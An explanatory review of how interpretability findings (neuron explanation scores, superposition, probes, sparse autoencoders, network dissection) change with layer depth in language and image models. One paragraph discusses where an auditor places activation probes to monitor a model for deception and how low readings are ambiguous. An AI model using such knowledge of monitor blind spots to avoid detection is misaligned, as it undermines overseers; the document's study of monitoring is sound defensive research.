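# Why interpretability results vary across network depth

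## Layers, features and how interpretability is scored

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of processing stages, or layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent. Researchers usually pick a layer, apply a method to its activations and report the result. The same method on the same network can give clear results at one depth and almost none at another, partly because the network does different work at different depths and partly because the methods suit some layers better than others.

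### What a layer does

In a convolutional image network, each layer slides a set of small filters over the grid of numbers from the previous layer. Each filter produces a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Channels in deeper layers can respond to larger patches of the picture and to combinations of simpler patterns. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces this observation to 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of the classifier AlexNet and increasingly complex patterns in deeper layers.

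Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream. A layer changes that vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the two steps as additions, which combine into

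h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

A researcher can therefore study either what a layer adds or the running total in the residual stream. The total changes slowly even when the additions have nothing in common. Suppose thirty layers have each added a vector of the same length, all at right angles to one another. When layer 31 adds one more such vector, the cosine similarity between the old total and the new one is √(30/31), or about 0.98. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) built an index of how many distinct states the stream passes through. They showed that unrelated updates of equal size give a value of 2L/(L+1) for a model of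 L layers, which is always below two. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored even lower, largely because the updates of real layers resemble one another. They warn against concluding that the layers are idle. For the same reason, a measurement on the residual stream can stay flat across depth even when the layers do quite different jobs.

Layer numbers are not directly comparable across models because models have different numbers of layers. Among the models Gahtan and colleagues measured, Pythia models have 6 to 24 layers, OLMo-2 models have 16 to 40, and Qwen3.5 models have 24 to 64. Layer 12 is the last layer of one Pythia model but less than a fifth of the way through the largest Qwen3.5 model. Researchers therefore compare models by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the way from input (0%) to output (100%).

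There is evidence that relative depth is more than a convenient way to compare layers across models. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative position. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 models from five developers by feeding each model 2,048 web texts and finding each text's nearest neighbours at every layer, meaning the texts with the most similar activations. For one sample text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Llama's layer 30 shared six of ten with Gemma's layer 40, but none with Llama's own layer 10.

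The match is loose, though. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the first of those pairs is at 31% depth in Llama and 48% in Gemma, while the second is at about 95% in both. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of representations as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture. Relative depth can distinguish early layers from late ones, but a ten-point difference between two models is not very meaningful.

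### From the current token to the next one

In every language model that predicts text one token at a time, what a token's vector represents has to change between the first layer and the last, whatever the model's size or training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes both ends. At the first layer, the vector holds hardly any information beyond which token it belongs to. At the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding must be able to turn the vector into a prediction of the next token. In the text "The capital of France is", for example, the vector at the final position starts out representing the word "is" and by the end has to favour "Paris".

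The constraint fixes the two ends of the network, but not how fast the change between them comes or whether it comes in stages. Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude's layers into three bands, but report more gradual transitions in some models. Csordás and colleagues found a fairly sharp change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Layers in the first half altered the stream heavily, and skipping one of them disturbed the processing of later tokens. Layers in the second half added less, apart from the last few, and mostly adjusted the prediction for the current token. Most of these measurements used ten school-level mathematics problems, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

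An image classifier works under a similar constraint, with pixels at one end and scores for categories such as "tabby cat" at the other.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's hidden activation, or one channel in an image network. The term fits best inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes individual coordinates meaningful. The residual stream has no such function, so its coordinates are no more natural than those of any other set of axes.

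A direction is a more general unit, defined by a list of weights with one for each coordinate. Multiplying each coordinate of an activation by its weight and summing the results shows how far the activation points in that direction. A feature is a property of the input, or of the upcoming output, that the network represents, usually as a direction. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature affects the network's behaviour.

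Some neurons represent a single feature, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

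Superposition is the leading explanation. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this works in networks small enough to inspect completely, and their simplest geometry takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Three features, A, B and C, have to share two neurons. Let them point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

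A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Features are stored together as the sum of their directions. To read one back, each neuron value is multiplied by the matching entry in that feature's direction, and the products are added. The ReLU function then replaces a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
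| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, recovery is perfect, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. With two present, both are recovered at half strength. With three present, they cancel out and none is recovered. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs. If each is present half the time, that rises to half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence in training. When features were nearly always present, their networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension.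 Superposition appeared as the features became rarer.

The example also shows why looking at single neurons is misleading. Neuron 1 has the value −0.5 for both B and C, so it cannot be used alone to tell them apart, although the two neurons together separate them cleanly.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and finding a layer full of polysemantic neurons does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no feature directions overlap.

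### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to read one property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations at one layer. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers have also long worried that the probe learns the property by itself instead of finding it in the activations. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

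A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is a dictionary direction, fᵢ(x) is its strength, zero for most i on any given input, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many directions active at once. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. A standard SAE covers one location in one layer, so a comparison across depth compares separately trained dictionaries. Their sizes can differ too: Barez and colleagues report dictionaries of two to four times the activation's width for early layers and eight to sixteen times for late ones.

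An explanation score grades a written description of a unit, which can be a neuron or an SAE direction. Usually, one language model reads passages on which the unit was strongly active and describes what they have in common. A second model then uses only that description to estimate how active the unit is on each token of a text. The score is typically the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. It grades an input-side description, which covers what activates the unit. A different test is needed for an output-side description, which covers how the unit affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues want a good feature to have both, and want the two to agree. A low score can also result from a poor description or poor estimates by the language models, rather than a problem with the unit.

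The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final output step directly to a middle layer. This produces a list of likely next tokens at each depth. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the correct continuation, C, may enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. The method assumes that middle layers already use the format the output step requires. Early layers often use a different format, which makes their lists noise.

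Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. A common method takes the average activation on prompts that the model refuses, subtracts the average on prompts it answers, and adds a multiple of the difference. If refusals become more common, the direction has some causal influence on refusing. The effect of steering also depends on depth, and researchers often try many layers and choose the one that works best.

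Ablation instead removes something. Removing a direction w from an activation h means subtracting the component of h along w: h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. If performance on a task then drops, the task relied on what was removed. If performance doesn't change, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Three things that vary with depth

Statements such as "the middle layers are more interpretable" conflate three separate properties. Explainability is how well a description predicts a unit's activity. Polysemanticity is how many unrelated things the unit responds to. The type of feature is what the unit represents, such as spelling, grammar, topic or the next word.

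A unit's feature type, monosemanticity and explanation score can vary independently. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is polysemantic, yet a description that lists all four might predict its activity rather well. A neuron that only makes the word "Tuesday" more likely has one simple role, but it may be active after such varied text that no description of its inputs fits, which would give it a poor explanation score. Units can also differ in type but not in the other two properties. For example, an early unit for the written word "bank" and a later one for financial institutions can be equally monosemantic and equally easy to describe.

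*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) provides evidence on the type of feature without any of the tools above, using only the lengths and angles of token vectors in five language models. In early layers, function words such as "the" and "was" stood out because the closer another token's vector was to theirs in direction, the shorter it tended to be. The correlation between this effect and a word's grammatical class reached 0.8 in early layers and declined with depth. In BERT, an older model, zeroing the tokens with the strongest effect in early layers cut accuracy at labelling parts of speech from 91% to below 10% but spared tasks that depend on meaning. These results support a shift away from grammar with depth, but they don't show whether later units are easier to explain or less polysemantic.

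An auditor who checks a model for deception or other dangerous behaviour has to choose the layer at which to monitor activations. Running a probe at every layer takes little compute, but in a 64-layer model the auditor then has to decide which of 64 readings to trust. Readings that find little are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Gurnee and colleagues face the same ambiguity with their readout, which finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. The content may not exist there yet, or the method may fail at that depth. The auditor should move the monitor deeper if the content has yet to form, but needs a different tool if the method fails, because a deeper monitor may miss whatever happened earlier.

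## Single neurons in GPT-2 XL and Pythia

Two studies from May 2023 seem to disagree about early layers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. The descriptions fitted best in the first few layers and worse in later ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the Pythia models and found that early-layer neurons were the most mixed, with a single neuron responding to many unrelated phrases. The neurons that seemed to have one clear role were mostly in the middle layers.

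Both results can be true, because a neuron can be easy to describe and still be only one of many involved in a computation. How much of the difference this explains depends on what each method measured.

### How GPT-4 described the neurons

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. OpenAI ran its three-step procedure on every neuron.

In the first step, explanation, the team recorded the neuron's activations on a large sample of text. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the sample contained 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with a number beside each showing its activation, and wrote a short description.

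In the next step, simulation, GPT-4 received only the description and some new text, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the estimate is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, each weighted by the probability that the simulating model assigns to it.

The last step is to score the description by correlating the estimated activations with the real ones. Suppose a neuron has the activations in the first row below, and two candidate descriptions lead to the estimates in the other rows.

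| | The | report | is | due | on | Friday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 6 | |
| Estimate from "words about deadlines" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Estimate from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.39 |

The real activations average 3, and the estimates from "words about deadlines" average 2. Subtracting each row's average from its values, multiplying the two results for each token and adding the products gives 6 + 6 + 6 + 24 + 0 + 12 = 54. The squared differences in the two rows add up to 72 and 48, so the correlation is 54 / √(72 × 48) ≈ 54 / 58.8 ≈ 0.92. The description "days of the week" matches "Friday" but not the token with the highest activation, so its score is much lower. Doubling all the estimates would change neither score, because correlation depends on the pattern of activity, not its size.

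Real scores are calculated on more text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of ten excerpts, five where the neuron activates most strongly and five chosen at random. Most neurons are rarely active, so random text alone would contain few tokens on which a description could succeed.

Correlation does not show whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the output. OpenAI therefore also tried replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in words is

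ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron held at its average)

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means that they do no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it found was a reasonable substitute. People also tended to prefer descriptions with higher scores.

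### Scores by layer

Most of the neuron descriptions were poor, with an average score of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI calls most of these neurons "not very interesting".

Scores fell with depth. Most of Lee and colleagues' 1,000 best-explained neurons, which scored from 0.83 to 0.98, came from the first few layers, with a spike at layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at 0). Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10, just over a fifth of the way through, which is almost the same as the average for the whole model. If the two averages rest on the same kind of scoring, a steady decline from input to output is unlikely, because it would put layer 10 well above average. A steep drop in the first layers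 followed by a long, fairly flat stretch would fit better.

Scores also dropped sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

In an experiment on layer 10, the team studied directions in the layer's activations rather than individual neurons. It started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, better than about 98.5% of the individual neurons. So layer 10 contains directions that GPT-4 can describe, even though its neurons score poorly. The comparison somewhat favours the directions, because the team optimised them for the same score it reported.

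The scores also depend on the models that do the explaining and simulating. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. They kept GPT-4 as the explainer but used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and the average score was 0.23. Some drop was likely anyway, because a few of the selected neurons would have scored high by chance. But a weaker simulator can also lower the score of a correct description. The average of 0.151 therefore depends on GPT-4 and the chosen text as well as on GPT-2 XL.

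### Testing the best descriptions

A high score does not guarantee an accurate description either. Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each description, and only 64% of the fitting phrases activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the activating phrases. One neuron with the description "color-related words" was active on violet and pink, but not on magenta.

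Scoring can miss such errors because the scoring text rarely includes the words that would reveal them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about 2001. But if "2001" appeared in one excerpt out of every thousand, the five random excerpts would have only about a 0.5% chance of including it, and without it the description could get a perfect score.

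The team also tested whether the model relies on the neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with some neurons set to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the values of neurons selected by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answer about as often as replacing those of randomly selected neurons. Selecting number neurons by their descriptions worked better than chance, but far worse than selecting neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens.

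In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations (1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect. So the part of GPT-2 XL with the most describable neurons also depends on a large number of them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. In the middle and later layers, they saw effects only when they changed neurons in several consecutive layers together.

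### Probing Pythia with a few neurons at a time

Gurnee and colleagues chose features first and then looked for the neurons that represent them, rather than starting with a neuron and asking what it responds to. They tested over 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their tool was a probe that can use at most k neurons from a layer:

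score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. An ordinary probe combines all the neurons in a layer, so it can detect a feature without showing which neurons carry it, whereas a probe with k = 1 uses only one neuron.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,000 neurons contains about 1.3 billion sets of three. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with the feature and text without it. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among those neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, then repeatedly dropped the ones with the smallest weights and retrained until k were left.

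Varying k, the number of neurons the probe can use, helps show how many neurons a layer uses to represent a feature. If one neuron is enough, it may be dedicated to the feature. If the probe fails with one neuron but works with several, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features. For example, a probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because the model represents being alive, being female and playing soccer separately. The probe can't distinguish these cases, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined how the neurons behaved on much more text.

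For the early layers, "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used 21 compound terms such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. It looked for neurons that were active on the full term but not when either word appeared in another pair. Many neurons distinguished these cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

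The researchers used "social security" to show how a layer can still tell such terms apart. Three neurons in one layer were all active on the term, but each was also active on other phrases, sometimes more strongly. These other phrases differed between neurons, and none activated all three strongly, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the text. This is superposition in a real language model, and it works for the same reason as the triangle of three features in two neurons. Only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so the features never occur together and hardly interfere.

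Gurnee and colleagues think that early layers mainly join tokens into more meaningful units in this way. Common phrases far outnumber neurons, so it is almost unavoidable that phrases share neurons. To check whether the pattern was specific to early layers, they worked out what the weights of neurons in superposition should look like. In their idealised model, such a neuron has large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that a partial match does not activate it. The product of the two stood out in roughly the first 25% of the Pythia models' layers. This evidence is indirect, but unlike the case studies, it treats every layer in the same way.

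### Context neurons in the middle layers

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues looked for features of a whole passage, such as its language. They averaged each neuron's activations over the passage and trained the probe on the averages. Several neurons appeared to be dedicated to a single context, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. The Go neuron, in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model, was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

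Ablation showed that the models use these neurons. Setting the French neuron in the smallest model to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore look equally dedicated in both models but be far less important in the larger one, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000.

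Showing that a neuron responds to nothing else is much harder. The French neuron was also active on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons were inactive inside code comments. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers had an F1 score above 0.95, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of titles found. But titles explained less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. Gurnee and colleagues therefore say they cannot prove that any neuron is monosemantic.

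### Easy to describe, but shared

OpenAI's method would probably give a good score to neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model, the one that responds to "prime factors", even though Gurnee and colleagues use it as an example of polysemanticity. When they searched 10 billion tokens for the text that activated it most, 16 of the top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". From such examples, an explainer would describe the fragment, and a simulator would easily recognise it. The neuron's other triggers would lower the score only if they appeared in the random excerpts, which total 320 tokens if there are five of 64 tokens each. Even then the effect might be small, because activations there would usually be weaker than in the top excerpts.

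Early neurons are especially likely to score well because many of them respond to particular tokens or short phrases, which a description can list. A neuron that depends on the meaning of a paragraph needs a longer description and a better simulator. Early neurons may also score well just because the same word forms recur in the excerpts that activate them most. A comparison with a network of random weights can test for this.

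The middle-layer results are easier to reconcile, because a layer can contain clear context neurons and still be hard to explain as a whole. OpenAI averaged over every neuron, whereas Gurnee and colleagues searched for particular features and reported the neurons that matched. If 50 of the 6,400 neurons in a GPT-2 XL layer had perfect descriptions, they would raise an average score of 0.15 by less than 0.01.

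Huang and colleagues' intervention results in GPT-2 XL support this reading, since the early layer's causal effect was spread over many neurons. But a complete test would measure how well a description fits each neuron and how many unrelated triggers that neuron has, using the same neurons for both measurements at every depth. These studies used different models and did not do that. The Pythia case studies also compare different features at different depths. Common phrases are numerous and never overlap, while a passage has only one main language, so phrases would be more likely to share neurons in any layer. It is therefore unclear how much of the contrast is due to depth.

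### Human annotators and inactive neurons

An earlier study relied on people. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. Feed-forward layer is another name for the MLP, and the study describes it as a kind of memory:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The vector kᵢ, or key, determines which inputs activate neuron i. The function f is ReLU. When the neuron is active, it adds the vector vᵢ, or value, to the residual stream.

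Graduate students read the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 sampled neurons, ten per layer, and looked for patterns shared by at least three passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 onwards, patterns based on topic or meaning became more common, such as passages about television shows. In a follow-up with 1,600 neurons, removing the last word of a passage changed the activation less in upper layers, which also suggests that those neurons depend less on exact wording.

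People could find patterns at every depth, but the kind of pattern changed. This doesn't contradict the falling scores in GPT-2 XL, because the students only had to find something that three strong examples share, which is much easier than predicting a neuron's activity on every token of new text. Although each neuron had only one annotator, the study makes it more plausible that some of the fall came from the difficulty of simulating topics rather than from a lack of structure in the later neurons.

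Geva and colleagues also looked at what the neurons do to the output. They applied the model's final output step to each value vector and checked whether the top-ranked word matched the next word in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% from layer 11, compared with 0.0004% by chance. As with the logit lens, the low rate in early layers might only mean that those layers use a different format.

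Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, whose neurons are either at zero or active, and counted how often each neuron was active on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons were never active. Nearly all of these "dead" neurons were in the first half of the model. This finding fits less easily with the Pythia results.

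Many of the remaining early neurons were detectors for a few tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, and most of them each detected variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered different ones, so together they covered more than 10,000. Voita and colleagues found similar specialisation for sequences of two and three tokens.

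Over 80% of the token detectors also pushed the residual stream away from the tokens that triggered them. A neuron that detects "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowered the score of "weather". Such neurons help replace the current token with a prediction of the next one. Describing this one as a neuron for the word "weather" would be accurate and would probably get a high explanation score, but it would omit the neuron's effect on the output.

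Voita and colleagues propose that early layers have few enough concepts for some to get their own neurons, while later layers have too many. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the early layers are the ones with too many concepts for their neurons. Both patterns could exist in the same layer. A model might have dedicated neurons for frequent or important words and use superposition for the much larger number of phrases, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks would suggest. The 5,351 token detectors are also a small minority in a model with more than 35,000 neurons per layer.

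The dead neurons are harder to reconcile with crowding. If a layer has too many features for its neurons, it is strange that most of the neurons go unused. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test text, a possibility Voita and colleagues raise. OPT and Pythia may also differ. The share of dead neurons grew with model size, and the largest Pythia model in the study has about a tenth of the parameters of the largest OPT model. How often later neurons are active does not show how many unrelated things they respond to, so the claim about crowded later layers remains a hypothesis.

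### Later explainers

Researchers have since improved all three steps of the OpenAI method. Lee and colleagues found that a list of tokens and numbers was a poor format for a weaker explainer. When they instead showed GPT-3.5 ordinary text followed by a list of the most active words, the average score for random GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The format made no clear difference when GPT-4 was the explainer.

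Like Huang and colleagues, the research group EleutherAI criticises simulation scoring for favouring descriptions that cover the active examples while barely penalising those that cover too much. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's pipeline, which was built for SAE directions and changes both the examples and the test. The explainer sees 40 short examples drawn from a range of activation strengths. Descriptions tended to be precise but too narrow when based on only the strongest examples, and sampling evenly from weak to strong could make them too vague.

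Paulo and colleagues then use the description to classify text in two ways. In detection scoring, a language model is given the description and whole passages, and picks out the passages that should activate the unit. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. A description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Comparing the two scores could therefore show when a unit looks easy to explain only because it responds to a common word. The pipeline can also score descriptions of a unit's effect on the output, which helps when no simple description of its inputs exists.

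Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, also studied individual neurons but put more effort into describing them. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model. Its neurons can have strongly negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron got two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative. A version of GPT-4o mini trained for the task wrote 25 candidates for each description, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one.

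For one neuron in layer 31, four of five candidate explanations scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including "mentions of stability, reliability" and a vague reference to technical terms. The fifth described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. This neuron is close to the end of the network and has a simple pattern, but an explainer with only one attempt would probably have missed the pattern.

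On a test with 100 neurons, the selected descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The team had trained the simulator that produced these scores on similar machine-written descriptions. With a simulator without this training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Changing only the simulator therefore moved the average for the selected descriptions by 0.23, which is more than the average score for GPT-2 XL. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not recognise.

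The trend across layers also differed. In Llama, the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through, and then rose. Two other explainers gave a similar curve on 2,000 neurons, although all three explainers were either GPT-4o mini or derived from it through training. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores formed two clusters, one for neurons that the descriptions fit well and one for neurons they fit badly, which the layer average does not reflect. The model, text, explainer and simulator all differed from those in OpenAI's study, so it is unclear which of them changed the trend, but the Llama results show that the decline in GPT-2 XL is not a general rule for transformers.

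## Image networks: ResNet-50 and vision transformers

Researchers studied depth in image classifiers before they studied it in language models. In the standard account from that work, early layers detect edges and colours, middle layers detect textures and parts of objects, and late layers detect whole objects. There is good evidence for this change in feature type, but it is less clear whether late units are also easier to explain or less polysemantic. Two studies from 2025 measured polysemanticity in the same kind of network and found opposite trends near the output.

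### From edges to objects

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compared a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens. Online workers looked at the images that most activated each unit and assigned the unit to one of six types, from simple elements and colours to whole objects and scenes. In the object network, units for parts of objects were most common around the fourth of the five convolutional layers. The type of feature changed with depth, but people could describe a consistent pattern in about 60% of units at every layer.

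Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a collection of images in which people had already labelled over a thousand concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each channel, the method finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It marks those positions in every image and compares the marked area with the area of each concept:

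IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports more object and scene detectors at higher layers in every architecture it tested. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found most of a scene classifier's object detectors in the last few of its 13 convolutional layers. One of these detectors detected airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes.

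*Prune and distill* (2022) supports the same account without using a list of concepts. It measured how much single units in the classifier VGG-16 reveal about an image's category, and trained linear classifiers on pools of 250 units. By both measures, category information emerged in late layers.

The most detailed catalogue covers the first five layers of InceptionV1, where researchers sorted 1,056 neurons into families by hand. The first layer mostly detects edges at particular angles and contrasts between colours. In the third, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines, and detectors for tiny curves and corners appear. The fourth layer combines these curves to detect small circles, and the fifth detects fur, object boundaries and crude heads. The researchers estimated that they understood about 80% of these early neurons, but only about 30% of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the whole network.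 This suggests that explainability falls with depth, although the researchers had also concentrated on the early layers.

### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection finds more labelled units in later layers, which seems to show the opposite. Part of that rise comes from its list of concepts, which has 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 object parts, but only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The list has no category for edges or curves, so a layer of perfect edge detectors would score close to zero.

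The threshold is also harder for colours to pass than for rare objects, because a concept that covers far more pixels than a channel marks can only have a low IoU. Every pixel has one of the eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, while a channel marks about 0.5%. Even if all the marked pixels had the right colour, the IoU would be only 0.5 / 9 ≈ 0.055, just above the threshold. A colour that covered more than 12.5% of the pixels could never pass.

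Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels for AlexNet's units. The first column of results in the table gives the number of units that people could interpret. The other two columns cover only those units and give the share of labels that raters accepted, first for labels written by people and then for automatic labels.

| Layer | Units people could interpret | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
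|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels improved by 34 percentage points between the first and last layers, and the human labels by only 9. Units in later layers were somewhat easier for people to interpret, but the automatic method exaggerates the difference. Similar errors occurred in work on InceptionV1, including a whisker detector whose closest match on the list of labels was "cat".

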